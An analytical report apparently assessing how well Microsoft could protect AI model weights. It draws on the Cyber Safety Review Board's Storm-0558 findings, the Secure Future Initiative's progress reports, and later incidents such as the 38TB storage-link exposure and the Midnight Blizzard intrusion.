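Microsoft's account of the environment that held its keys lists background checks, separate accounts, secured workstations, hardware tokens for logging in, and permissions that last only as long as a task requires. As described, these controls are stricter than anything the Framework specifically promises for model weights. If the leading hypothesis is right, they failed to protect the key because a copy ended up somewhere less secure. Otherwise, either somebody got past the controls in a way Microsoft cannot identify, or the theft happened before they were all in place.

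### How the Board investigated

The Board collected evidence from 20 organisations, including victims such as the State and Commerce departments, investigators such as the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, security companies, and the rival cloud providers Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft answered questions in meetings and in writing from November 2023. The Board's chair and deputy chair thanked the company for "full cooperation" and believed it had answered every question to the best of its ability.

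The Board depended on that cooperation because it could not compel anyone to provide information, as Representative Andrew Garbarino noted at a June 2024 hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *A Cascade of Security Failures*, transcript, 2025).

Much of what the Board learned about Microsoft's internal systems came from Microsoft. The footnotes on the halt in key rotation, the missing alert and the 2021 intrusion mostly cite meetings with the company. These facts embarrass Microsoft, which makes them more credible. Its more favourable claims, such as the claim that the group used the key only for email, need more caution because outsiders had few ways to check them.

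Some of the evidence was independent. The State Department had its own logs, and US investigators obtained a copy of the disk from a server the attackers had rented. CISA reproduced the group's method of extracting email and later confirmed that it matched by examining the attackers' tools. CISA could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key.

Much of the report's force comes from comparing Microsoft with other cloud providers. Investigators believe the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, has ties to Storm-0558. The Aurora attackers had studied how companies run their login systems and manage their keys. Google responded by rebuilding its identity system. It now records as many tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise a token it never issued. Amazon's cloud business gives each user or role its own keys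 and derives signatures that authorise only one action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair.

These descriptions come from the Board's meetings with the three companies, which compete with Microsoft and had an interest in looking good. The Board does not describe inspecting their systems. Still, it found that every safeguard it recommended for login systems was in use at one or more major providers, which makes it hard to argue that Microsoft's weaknesses were unavoidable at its scale.

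### Why the Board called the security culture "inadequate"

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It also judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul, on seven grounds:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. It did not detect the loss of the key itself and relied on a customer to report something odd.
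3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It failed to detect the compromised laptop from the acquired company before letting it connect to the corporate network.
5. It did not correct its inaccurate public statements about the incident in good time.
6. In a separate attack, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, Russian state hackers reached corporate email, source code and internal systems.
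7. Its products are so widespread and so important that it must meet the highest standards.

The halt in key rotation is the strongest evidence about Microsoft's culture because it was a decision, whereas a developer at any company can misunderstand a software library. Microsoft had a real reason to stop manual rotation after the outage, since the process could take its services down. But it then left old keys active for two years without finishing the automatic replacement or setting up an alert. The Board saw this as a sign that the company had not managed security risks in proportion to the threat.

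The Russian attack adds less evidence, because the Board did not investigate it and relied on what Microsoft had published. Microsoft's importance to its customers justifies demanding more of the company but is not evidence of how it behaved.

The Board also inferred from the decisions it had reviewed that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized" investment in security. The report contains no security budgets, staffing figures or internal messages that would show how managers weighed security against other goals. The evidence that Microsoft left known weaknesses in place is therefore better than the evidence about why it did so. The Board acknowledged that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its judgement on all of them together.

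Some of the evidence favours Microsoft. The FBI told the Board that the company's help was critical to understanding the attack and identifying the targets. Microsoft invalidated the key eight days after State's call and finished its main repairs by early July. It was slower to contact CISA because it was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause.

### What could have stopped the intrusion

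According to the Board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for ageing keys. The claim about the alert is slightly too strong, since an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. If the missing check had been in place, the group could still have read consumer mailboxes, but not those of the State Department or other enterprise customers. The Board also listed safeguards that would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the attack.

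| Safeguard | Microsoft's position at the time | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, automatic key replacement | Manual in the consumer system, then stopped in 2021 | The 2016 key would have expired long before |
| A record of every token issued | Microsoft accepted tokens it had never issued | The forged tokens would have matched no record |
| Separate keys for different customers | One key worked for all consumers and, through the flaw, for enterprises | The stolen key would have opened fewer accounts |
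| The same checking software in every service | Different services used different libraries | A missing check would have been less likely and easier to repair |
| Secret data inside each genuine token | No alarm for tokens that did not match Microsoft's own method | A forgery without the data could have raised an alarm |
| Isolated storage for keys | Microsoft had "insufficiently protected" the key material | The theft would have been harder |

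Most of these safeguards limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. It is unclear how Microsoft could have prevented the theft itself, because nobody knows how it happened. Regular replacement would have made the 2016 key useless, but a group with lasting access to the place where Microsoft kept its keys might have stolen a newer one. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also obtained other keys or sensitive data. The claim that the intrusion was preventable is therefore well supported for the break-in to the mailboxes, but less so for the theft of the key.

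### What the Board recommended

The report contains 25 recommendations. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines, and to hold leaders at all levels accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new features until it had made substantial security improvements.

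The Board asked cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs. It proposed a minimum standard under which any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider itself, would produce a record that the customer could see and the provider would keep for at least six months. The intrusion explains the request, because the State Department had paid for the log that exposed the attack, while most other affected customers could not see what had happened to their own mail.

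Recommendation 5 is the most relevant to employees' access. It asks all cloud providers to log every access to their identity systems, to other systems whose compromise would endanger a whole environment, and to the private keys stored in them. It also asks them to analyse these logs continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders as well as outsiders. Providers should keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

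For the 2016 key, this would have meant keeping records from its creation until at least the middle of 2025. Such records might have shown whether and when anyone copied the key from its protected environment. They would also have helped to distinguish an employee's actions from an impostor's if someone had compared the records with other evidence, such as the device and location behind each login.

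The Board's advice covered signing keys and similar secrets and did not mention AI models. Microsoft knew of this advice when it published the Framework ten months later, but it did not promise a comparable record of who accesses the weights of a high-scoring model.

The Board recommended storing keys in isolated systems, with dedicated hardware where feasible. This hardware, called a hardware security module, can sign a token without releasing the key to the computer requesting the signature. The Board accepted that traditional modules may not work at every scale, but thought providers should still isolate keys and release as little key material as possible. It also recommended that large companies check newly acquired businesses for intruders, and that CISA ask cloud providers every year which of the safeguards they use and publish the answers.

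The Board had no power to enforce any of this. TechTarget reported that the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the Board's, in January 2025, which left no members to check on Microsoft's progress.

### How far the findings reach

The Board investigated one intrusion in depth. It did not audit Microsoft as a whole or examine a sample of attacks the company had stopped. Successful defences rarely lead to public investigations, so a single breach cannot show how often Microsoft's controls fail.

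The FBI and CISA considered the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state actor that knew identity systems especially well. At the June hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, called the intrusion unsophisticated and blamed basic, well-known weaknesses. Both descriptions are partly true, since the attackers were unusually capable but also benefited from an old key that should have been retired. A defeat by such a group does not show that Microsoft would fail against most cybercrime groups, the threat the Framework names. But less capable attackers can also exploit weaknesses like an ageing key and an infected laptop.

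There is little evidence about whether a malicious insider was involved. Microsoft told the Board that its own insider threat investigation had found no sign of one and that it considered insider involvement unlikely. The Board reported this finding but did not describe an investigation of its own. Microsoft's conclusion may well be right, given Storm-0558's history of attacking login systems from outside. But the company lacked the logs to show how the key left its systems, so an employee who copied it might have left no more evidence than an outsider. Although the case does not show that an employee betrayed Microsoft, the company's inability to trace the loss of one of its most sensitive secrets would be a serious weakness against insiders as well.

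Another possible objection is that some of the Board's members came from industry. Robert Silvers, its chair, told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that members disclosed their assets and income and that ethics officials checked for conflicts of interest before each review. Heather Adkins, who led security engineering at Google, and a handful of other members recused themselves from the Microsoft case. Of the 12 members who took part, eight were federal officials, and the other four came from a bank, a telecoms company, a think tank and a non-profit security organisation.

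One of those four, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software and was among the organisations the Board interviewed. This is a reason for some caution, though more about the comparison with other companies than about the central facts, which came largely from Microsoft and the victims. Competitors probably influenced the report mostly through the information they gave about themselves.

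Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was probably a mistake to have Microsoft's competitors on the Board. Representative Seth Magaziner then noted for the record that they had recused themselves from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. Smith said he was less concerned about how the process had worked in this case than about how people might use it in future. Microsoft did not cite bias to dispute the Board's facts.

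### Microsoft's reply to Congress

In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation". He said 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four directed at the company and 12 at all cloud providers, and promised to act on all 16. He wrote that Microsoft was already moving its consumer and enterprise identity systems to a new system that creates and stores keys in hardware security modules, and that it had made significant progress on replacing keys automatically.

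Microsoft's acceptance makes the report stronger evidence, because the company knew more about the intrusion than anyone except the attackers and had every reason to contest an error in a document that damaged its reputation. But the acceptance does not prove that every inference about Microsoft's culture was correct, since the company may have judged that a public fight with an important customer would do it more harm than an apology.

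The Board had concluded that Microsoft drifted away from a 2002 instruction by its co-founder, Bill Gates, to choose security over new features. Asked whether it had, Smith answered "No". He thought the bigger mistake was hiring so many security specialists that other employees came to rely on them too much. This explanation is compatible with much of what the Board found, but it attributes the problem to how Microsoft divided the work, whereas the Board blamed the priorities of Microsoft's leaders.

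The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Smith defended that too. "That's the way it should work," he told the committee, arguing that nobody can see everything on a network and that different organisations notice different things. Customers have a better view of what is normal in their own mailboxes, but Microsoft was in the best position to recognise a token that its own systems had never issued, and it had no alarm for that. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits.

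Smith conceded more about logs, saying he wished that Microsoft had "moved faster and had gone farther". He said the company would now keep logs for six months for all its enterprise offerings and give customers access to them at no extra charge. Microsoft was also appointing a senior security officer to oversee the integration of acquired companies, to address the weakness that the Affirmed laptop had exposed.

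The company also linked executive pay to security. From July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus for its 16 most senior people would depend on cybersecurity. When Magaziner asked how large that part was, Smith guessed 15 to 20% of cash pay, and much less once shares were included. A third of that is about 5 to 7% of cash pay, which is a real incentive but a small one for executives who receive much of their income in shares.

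Smith agreed to publish deadlines for the reforms, but wanted to discuss with CISA how much detail to release because Russia would read it too. When responding to the suggestion that Microsoft put security before new features, he said the company had moved people to security work, which might have slowed or stopped other projects. He was not aware of any change to Microsoft's revenue forecasts.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described his testimony as a mix of accepting responsibility and deflecting criticism. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, was more encouraging. He wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to clear out old technology and strengthen its basic security.

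Smith was least convincing about the stolen key. Replying to a suggestion that the attackers had been inside Microsoft's systems for two years, he said he thought they had taken the key in 2021 and "kept it in storage until they were ready to use it". That is plausible, but Microsoft had no direct evidence that the theft happened in 2021. Asked whether the Chinese could still get into the corporate network, he replied, "No, not with anything they did before." Microsoft had invalidated the stolen key, replaced others and repaired the flaw that let the stolen key open work mailboxes. But it did not know how the attackers had taken the key, so, as the Board had pointed out, it could not know whether it had closed the way in.

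## The Secure Future Initiative and its progress reports

Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), an overhaul of its security, before the Board finished its report. SFI covers the company's own systems as well as the products it sells, and includes most of the reforms that Smith promised Congress. If Microsoft guards its secrets better now than in 2023, SFI is the most likely reason. But nearly all the figures on SFI's results come from Microsoft.

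### From three aims to 28 objectives

Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, launched the programme in November 2023 with an email to staff that two other senior executives also signed. In it, Microsoft (2023) set three aims: to build security into the way its engineers write software, to check identities the same way across all products, and to cut the time it takes to deal with cloud vulnerabilities by 50%. The email does not mention Storm-0558, although much of the second aim reads like a list of fixes for that intrusion. Microsoft's services would all use the same standard libraries for logins. Signing keys would move into hardware security modules and confidential computing, and software would replace them frequently with "no potential for human access, whatsoever".

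Microsoft expanded SFI in May 2024, after the Board's report and the Russian break-in it mentioned. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) sets out three principles: security comes first in the design of a product, protections are on by default, and controls keep improving once a product is in use. Microsoft divides the work under these principles into six areas, which it calls pillars, with 28 objectives in all.

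| Pillar | Objectives | One of them | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | 7 | Replace signing keys quickly and automatically, and keep them in hardware | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 |
| Tenants and production systems | 6 | Admit only secure, managed devices | The infected laptop from Affirmed Networks |
| Networks | 3 | Divide production networks into isolated segments | Intruders who get in can move around |
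| Engineering systems | 5 | Give people only the access to source code that they need | Russian hackers reached source code |
| Monitoring and detection | 4 | Keep all security logs for at least two years | No logs could show how the key was lost |
| Response and remediation | 3 | Make public messages faster and more accurate | The late correction about the crash dump |

Eighteen of the 28 objectives contain the figure 100%, and none has a deadline. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CPO Magazine that most organisations have neither the will nor the technical ability to reach such goals, but that any that did would be well placed to repel most intrusions. Microsoft soon qualified the goals, writing in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) that in many cases it would "never achieve 100%" because the amount of work changes along the way. That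 is realistic for a company whose staff set up new accounts and servers every day. But because the objectives have no deadlines and the amount of work keeps changing, outsiders cannot tell when Microsoft has missed one.

Microsoft also appointed deputies to its chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, and made each accountable for security in one division or function. The September report lists 13 such areas, including artificial intelligence. Tsyganskiy and the deputies form a council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. Senior leaders review SFI every week, and the directors receive an update every quarter. In late 2025 Microsoft added a deputy for suppliers and other third parties, which matters for model weights because outside companies also serve some of Microsoft's models.

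Part of senior leaders' pay now depends on security, though Smith's figures suggest that the sum is small. Since the 2025 financial year, security has also been a "Core Priority" in every employee's performance review, which should include AI researchers as well as security staff. The September report does not give the weight of security relative to other goals, such as finishing a model on time, so the rule could cost someone a bonus or be only a formality.

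The same report acknowledges that developers and operators tend to "work around" security when it gets in the way of their productivity, so Microsoft wants each new standard to make their work easier too. That goal is sensible for most software, but it is harder to achieve for model weights because the strongest controls in RAND's study, such as isolated storage and a second person's approval, slow researchers down by design.

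### Which of the Board's recommendations SFI answers

Microsoft claimed in May 2024 that its goals matched every recommendation the Board had addressed to it or to cloud providers in general. An appendix to the September report gives the status of 17 recommendations, one more than Smith had counted in June. Microsoft marked two as complete and 13 as in progress. For the other two, which concern how to notify victims, it wrote "Eager to collaborate".

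Some of Microsoft's responses are substantial. It gave all business customers audit logs that had previously required a premium licence, and raised the free storage period from 90 to 180 days, close to the six months the Board had asked for. In its public and US government clouds, it finished moving the keys that sign access tokens into hardware modules, for both the consumer and enterprise login systems, and automated their replacement. It also began adding secret data to tokens to make forgeries easier to detect, a safeguard on the Board's list, although few services used this at the time.

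Microsoft's response to Recommendation 5, on recording access to identity systems, is more mixed. The September report describes two years of central logs for those systems, which cover the whole life of every current signing key. It also describes alerts that page staff whenever anyone interacts with the systems that hold the keys. The alerts are an improvement on 2023, when Microsoft did not notice it had lost a key. But the Board wanted companies to keep logs for two years after a key expires, and some logs for ten years or more. Microsoft does not commit to either period in the September report.

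The two completed recommendations belong to a group of three about Microsoft's own security culture, including the Board's call for a public plan with specific timelines. As evidence of completion, Microsoft cites its executive summary and its pages on culture and governance. These describe training, reviews and new posts but give no timetable for the 28 objectives. Smith had told Congress that he would discuss with CISA how much detail to release, so a private timetable may exist, but the Board had asked for a public one.

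Microsoft kept working on new features during SFI. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Paul Thurrott, a journalist who has long covered the company, objected to its description of SFI as the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. He pointed out that Microsoft had to halt development of its core software during its 2002 security drive and did not do so this time, though he thought it seemed sincere about improving. The Board had only asked Microsoft to consider putting features second, and moving engineers to security work partly answers that request. Microsoft estimated that effort as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. This figure measures labor, and a company can work hard on security without protecting its most valuable files.

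### Controls that could protect model weights

None of the 28 objectives mentions model weights or names insiders as a threat. But weights are stored on servers, and people reach them through accounts, devices and networks that SFI is supposed to cover. Several of its controls would make the weights harder to steal if Microsoft applies them to the machines that train and run its models.

The most advanced measure is phishing-resistant login, which uses methods such as passkeys that give a fake website nothing an attacker could reuse. By September 2024, Microsoft had also introduced video identity checks for 95% of the internal users of its office systems, to stop impostors from obtaining credentials when an account is set up or recovered. Both measures protect against impostors but not against real insiders.

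On its page of progress by objective, which follows the November 2025 report, Microsoft reports that all access to its production systems requires a locked-down device. An infected laptop like the one from Affirmed Networks should no longer be able to reach those systems. Microsoft does not list the devices' restrictions, but if they block USB drives and unapproved programs, they would also obstruct an insider.

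With just-in-time access, employees have no permanent administrator rights and request temporary ones when a task requires them. This shortens the time a stolen account is useful and leaves a record of each request. By late 2025 Microsoft required it for administrators of its engineering systems. The company also reviews access to those systems every 180 days. A researcher who changed teams the day after a review could therefore keep their old access for almost six months if nobody removed it. The Framework promises access list hygiene but gives no interval, so Microsoft may check access to weights more often than this, or less.

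Isolation limits how far an intruder can get. Microsoft divides its cloud into tenants, which are separate organisations with their own users and permissions. A password or certificate stored in one tenant sometimes gives access to another, and removing such links stops an intruder who breaks into a forgotten test system from reaching an AI cluster. Isolation is less useful against researchers who already work inside the cluster.

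Hardware modules suit signing keys particularly well because keys are tiny. Terabytes of model weights do not fit in a module, and storing the weights' encryption key there does not protect them while the model is running. Confidential computing is a closer parallel because it protects data during processing. By November 2025 Microsoft had moved about 95% of the virtual machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its enterprise login system, to confidential computing hardware. The company can therefore run a sensitive service this way at scale, but signing tokens takes far less computing than training a model on 16,000 chips.

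Logs would help Microsoft investigate a theft. In November 2025, 72% of its services fully complied with its standard logging format, and six of seven major categories of logs met the minimum retention period. The other services may still keep logs of another kind, but if the system that stores the weights were among the exceptions, investigators might again be unable to trace a loss.

Under the SFI, Microsoft requires a minimum number of approvers for changes to its code repositories, a control that resembles the second-person approval missing from the Framework. So the company already accepts that one engineer should not be able to alter important software alone. Extending the rule to exports of model weights would be a modest step, and Microsoft may have taken it without announcing it.

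The September 2024 report and Microsoft's online summaries of the three later reports give no figures for how many people can open model weights, how often they do so, or how many copies exist. The summary of the April 2025 report comes closest, as it mentions dedicated security and safety reviews in AI development.

### Four progress reports side by side

Microsoft has published four progress reports, seven or eight months apart. The figures below for the last three come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), posted that April; its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and the accompanying status page; and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) and the blog post that introduced it, *Securing our future* (2026). A dash means these pages give no comparable figure.

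| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives at target state | – | – | – | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | – | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Objectives with significant progress | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Total objectives | – | 28 | 28 | – |
| Phishing-resistant login | Enforced in production | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of users and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
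| Enterprise tokens checked by standard software | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Credentials isolated across boundaries | – | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Protection from unapproved software packages | – | – | About 89% complete | 83% of pipelines |
| Cloud flaws dealt with inside the target time | – | 73% | 72% | – |
| Automatic detections of attacks | – | Over 200 added | Over 250 in total | Over 350 in total |

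The July 2026 summary lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close, and twelve as having made significant progress. It does not give the total number of objectives, but if it is still 28, ten are in none of these groups. The combined number in the upper groups has grown by one with each report, from 16 to 17 to 18. The total may not be 28, because Microsoft's status page lists 29 objectives, with four under networks where the May 2024 plan had three, and warns that objectives "might shift over time". The July summary also does not specify whether "target state" means the original 100% or a more achievable figure.

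Some of the apparent progress reflects a change in what Microsoft counted. The figure for phishing-resistant login rose from 92% to 99.97%, but the first percentage covers employees' accounts for everyday office work and the last covers combinations of a user and a device. An employee with a laptop, a phone and a tablet counts once in the first figure and can count three times in the last. Between those two figures, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the post on the November report, referred to "employees and devices". Coverage has probably improved a great deal, but these percentages don't show by how much.

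The figure for software packages may have fallen. Microsoft's pipelines, the automated systems that build and test its code, download ready-made packages. An attacker who plants a malicious package can run programs inside a pipeline. In November 2025 Microsoft said the network isolation that blocks direct access to public package sources was about 89% complete. In July 2026 it reported that 83% of pipelines could not reach unapproved sources. The company may have counted more pipelines or applied a stricter test, or some pipelines may have lost the protection. Training a model depends on many outside packages, so it matters whether the AI teams' pipelines are among the 83%.

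Microsoft's promise to fix cloud flaws in half the time has become difficult to check. The 2024 objective kept the aim of reducing the time but dropped the 50% target. Later reports give a success rate, which appears to be the share of flaws that Microsoft dealt with inside a shortened deadline. The rate was 73% in April 2025 and 72% in November. Microsoft fairly attributes the flat result to a wider programme that covers more products and less serious flaws. But without the deadline or the average repair time, the rate does not show whether Microsoft halved the time it takes to fix flaws.

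Microsoft has also changed a measure in a way that makes the objective harder to complete. In November 2025 it began to track the use of standard login software in its consumer and internal identity systems too. But the published 94% still counts only tokens from Entra ID, and the key stolen in the Storm-0558 case belonged to the consumer system.

### What 0.03% leaves uncovered

Phishing-resistant login for 99.97% of user/device pairs is an excellent result, but the number of exceptions depends on the size of the fleet, which Microsoft does not give alongside the figure. Suppose that 200,000 people use an average of 2.5 devices each, or 500,000 pairs in total:

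500,000 × 0.0003 = 150 uncovered pairs

At the 99.6% that Microsoft reported in November 2025, the same fleet would have had 2,000. An attacker needs only one, if the account behind it gives access to something useful. The Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft's corporate email started from an old test account without multifactor authentication, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024).

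For model weights, what matters is whether any of the 150 pairs belong to people who can open the files. If 500 people have access and use three devices each, they account for 1,500 pairs. If the exceptions were spread at random, the chance that at least one fell within this group would be

1 − 0.9997^1,500 ≈ 36%

With 50 people instead of 500, it would be about 4%. The size of the permitted group therefore matters even when login protection is nearly perfect, and the Framework doesn't limit that size.

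In practice, exceptions are not random. Microsoft may have made sure that no sensitive team has any, which would put the real risk close to zero. Or the exceptions may be machines that are hard to bring into line, such as experimental equipment in research labs, and the AI teams could then have more than their share. Even where a pair is uncovered, other controls may still stop an intruder. The company-wide percentage does not show where the exceptions are or whether other controls protect them.

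The other percentages have the same limitation. Microsoft does not state how many credentials the 98.7% covers. By September 2024, it had applied isolation controls to more than 110,000 certificate registrations. If that were the total, the remaining 1.3% would be about 1,400 certificates that might let an intruder cross from one part of the company to another.

The reports still have some value as evidence. Microsoft published some unimpressive numbers, such as the 72%, which a company interested only in appearances would probably have left out. The figures for token checking and credential isolation rise steadily, as they would if real engineering work were being done. It is reasonable to believe that an outsider with a stolen password would have a much harder time at Microsoft now than in 2023.

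But these figures measure how widely Microsoft has installed a control, not how well it withstands a skilled attacker, and they would not fall if an employee misused legitimate access. Microsoft checks its own coverage and doesn't publish the data others would need to repeat the count. It does test some controls by attacking them, and according to the April 2025 summary, its red team's research prompted further protection for signing keys. Similar tests of the controls on model weights would be more informative than more precise figures for login coverage.

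### Outside views and a change of leadership

Reactions to the first progress report were fairly warm. Kevin Beaumont, a security analyst, called it "a good security transformation start", TechTarget reported. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-hunting company Bugcrowd, praised the new lines of accountability. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, approved of the appointments and staff reviews but had not yet seen "any practical, technical or transparency improvements". He wanted a detailed explanation of the Russian intrusion. His verdict was somewhat harsh on the technical side, since Microsoft had just reported moving its signing keys into hardware. His case on transparency was stronger, because outsiders could not check Microsoft's claims.

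A year later Paul Robichaux, a software executive who has written about Microsoft's products for decades, discussed the April 2025 report in Practical 365, a website for people who administer Microsoft systems. He thought Microsoft had clearly invested a great deal of time, money and thought in SFI, but wrote that whether it was working was "difficult to say from the outside". He also recalled a promise of quarterly public reports, though the May 2024 announcement mentions quarterly reviews only for Microsoft's directors. The public has waited more than six months between reports.

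Culture is harder to measure than login coverage. Microsoft reports that its engineers' sentiment about security rose by nine points between February 2024 and November 2025, and that more than 99% of full-time employees have completed a mandatory course. A survey can detect a change in attitudes, but staff know which answers their employer wants. Completing a course shows even less about how engineers act when a deadline is close.

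In September 2026, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) that Microsoft's leaders said the effort to reinvigorate the company's security culture after a series of high-profile attacks was producing results. They know the company better than outsiders do, but they are judging their own work, and part of their pay depends on it.

By then Bell, the programme's original leader, had moved to another role. In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Hayete Gallot would take over as head of security and that Bell would work on engineering quality. Nadella wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that he and Bell had planned the move for some time because Bell wanted to return to hands-on engineering. Gallot came from Google Cloud, where she had been president of customer experience for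 less than a year. Before that she had spent nearly 16 years at Microsoft, most recently in a commercial role, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*.

Gallot's background worried Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter that Lawfare carries. In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (2026), he feared that Microsoft now put selling security products ahead of making secure products. Later events partly fit that reading. In July, PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) that Gallot had replaced senior executives, was merging engineering teams and was developing more AI security products.

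However, Gallot's appointment is weak evidence that Microsoft's priorities have changed, and the division Gallot runs has always sold products. Under the structure Microsoft set up in 2024, the chief information security officer and the deputies, including the one for AI, are responsible for the company's own defences. The July 2026 report, published five months after the handover, shows further progress, but much of the work behind it probably began under Bell. The next report will be a better test of whether the new leadership is still pushing for progress on the ten or so lagging objectives.

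## Security incidents and outside discoveries at Microsoft since 2023

Incidents are a harsher test of Microsoft's controls than SFI's coverage figures, because in each one somebody got past a control or found it missing. Since 2023, outside researchers, journalists and Microsoft's own staff have uncovered failures in how the company shares files, retires old accounts, keeps logs and supervises engineers with privileged access. Microsoft depends on the same kinds of control to protect its model weights.

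Flaws in software that customers run themselves are less relevant because they reveal little about who inside Microsoft can open a sensitive file. Such flaws reflect on how well Microsoft writes and repairs its products. In July 2025, for example, attackers broke into many organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that the customers operated.

### A link to 38 terabytes

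The incident closest to Microsoft's AI work began well before the company formed its superintelligence team. Microsoft researchers had published image recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and told readers to download the files through a link to Microsoft's cloud storage. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* lists backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

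Azure lets users create such links on their own computers. The user picks the files, permissions and expiry date, and Azure keeps no record that the link exists. The storage account still looks private to an administrator. Cleaning up an access list would not have removed the link either, because it works for anyone who has it, not just for named accounts.

The researchers had also granted full control instead of read-only access. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. The link appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and expired in October 2021. The next day, someone at Microsoft extended it to 2051.

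Microsoft (2023) wrote that its routine scans of public code had detected this link, but that it had wrongly treated the finding as a false positive. It disabled the link two days after Wiz reported it, repaired the scanner and concluded that the link had exposed no customer data. Neither company reports whether anyone else used the link in those three years. Azure records the use of such links only if the owner switches on logging for each storage account.

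The exposed data was 7 to 14 times the size of MAI-Base-2's weights. Neither account mentions weights of an unreleased model among the files, and people whose job is to publish models have reason to share more freely than people who guard them. But employees with legitimate access had accidentally made terabytes of internal data public, and Microsoft acted only after an outsider contacted it. An employee could easily have done this on purpose wherever Azure allowed such links. The improved scanner looks for them in public code, so it would not catch one that an employee sent privately. Microsoft can block such links on a storage account, and whether it does so wherever it keeps weights matters more than the scanner.

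### Midnight Blizzard and the forgotten test account

The Russian break-in that the Board counted against Microsoft began in late November 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft launched SFI. A group guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and UK governments attribute it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

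The test account belonged to a separate tenant that Microsoft did not use for live services. In technical guidance published on 25 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) explained that Midnight Blizzard used the account to find and take over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The group then used the application to give itself access to employees' mailboxes. It read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

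Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began, by examining its own logs. This was better than in the Storm-0558 case, when the State Department had to alert the company. Microsoft disclosed the attack a week later. It also claimed that its current rules would require multifactor authentication if the same test tenant were set up today. This is probably true, but Microsoft had not applied those rules to its existing tenant. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) promised to bring its old systems up to current standards immediately, even where this disrupted its business.

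The attack continued after Microsoft disclosed it. The group tried to use passwords and other secrets that customers and Microsoft employees had emailed each other. By March, Microsoft (2024) had evidence that the group had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased some of its activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to US agencies, described the theft of their correspondence with Microsoft as "a grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered them to replace any exposed credentials.

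The intrusion is relevant to the "access control list hygiene" that the Framework promises. Applications can have access permissions, just as employees can, and a company may not notice when an application is no longer in use. If Microsoft reviews only the people who can open model weights, an old evaluation script or a discontinued research tool might still have access.

In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. Its March update said the group had reached some source code and did not mention AI systems, an omission that does not suggest the group reached them. A foreign intelligence service had therefore moved from an abandoned test account to code that Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to protect. Model weights are much larger than source code, however, so a limit on outgoing data that would barely have slowed the theft of code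 could have stopped a theft of weights.

### Gaps in the logs

Logs matter most against insiders, who don't need to break in. Microsoft failed to collect some of its customers' cloud security logs for much of September 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes the company's review, which traced the loss to a bug in programs that send records to its internal logging platform. Microsoft triggered the bug on 2 September while fixing a different fault in log collection.

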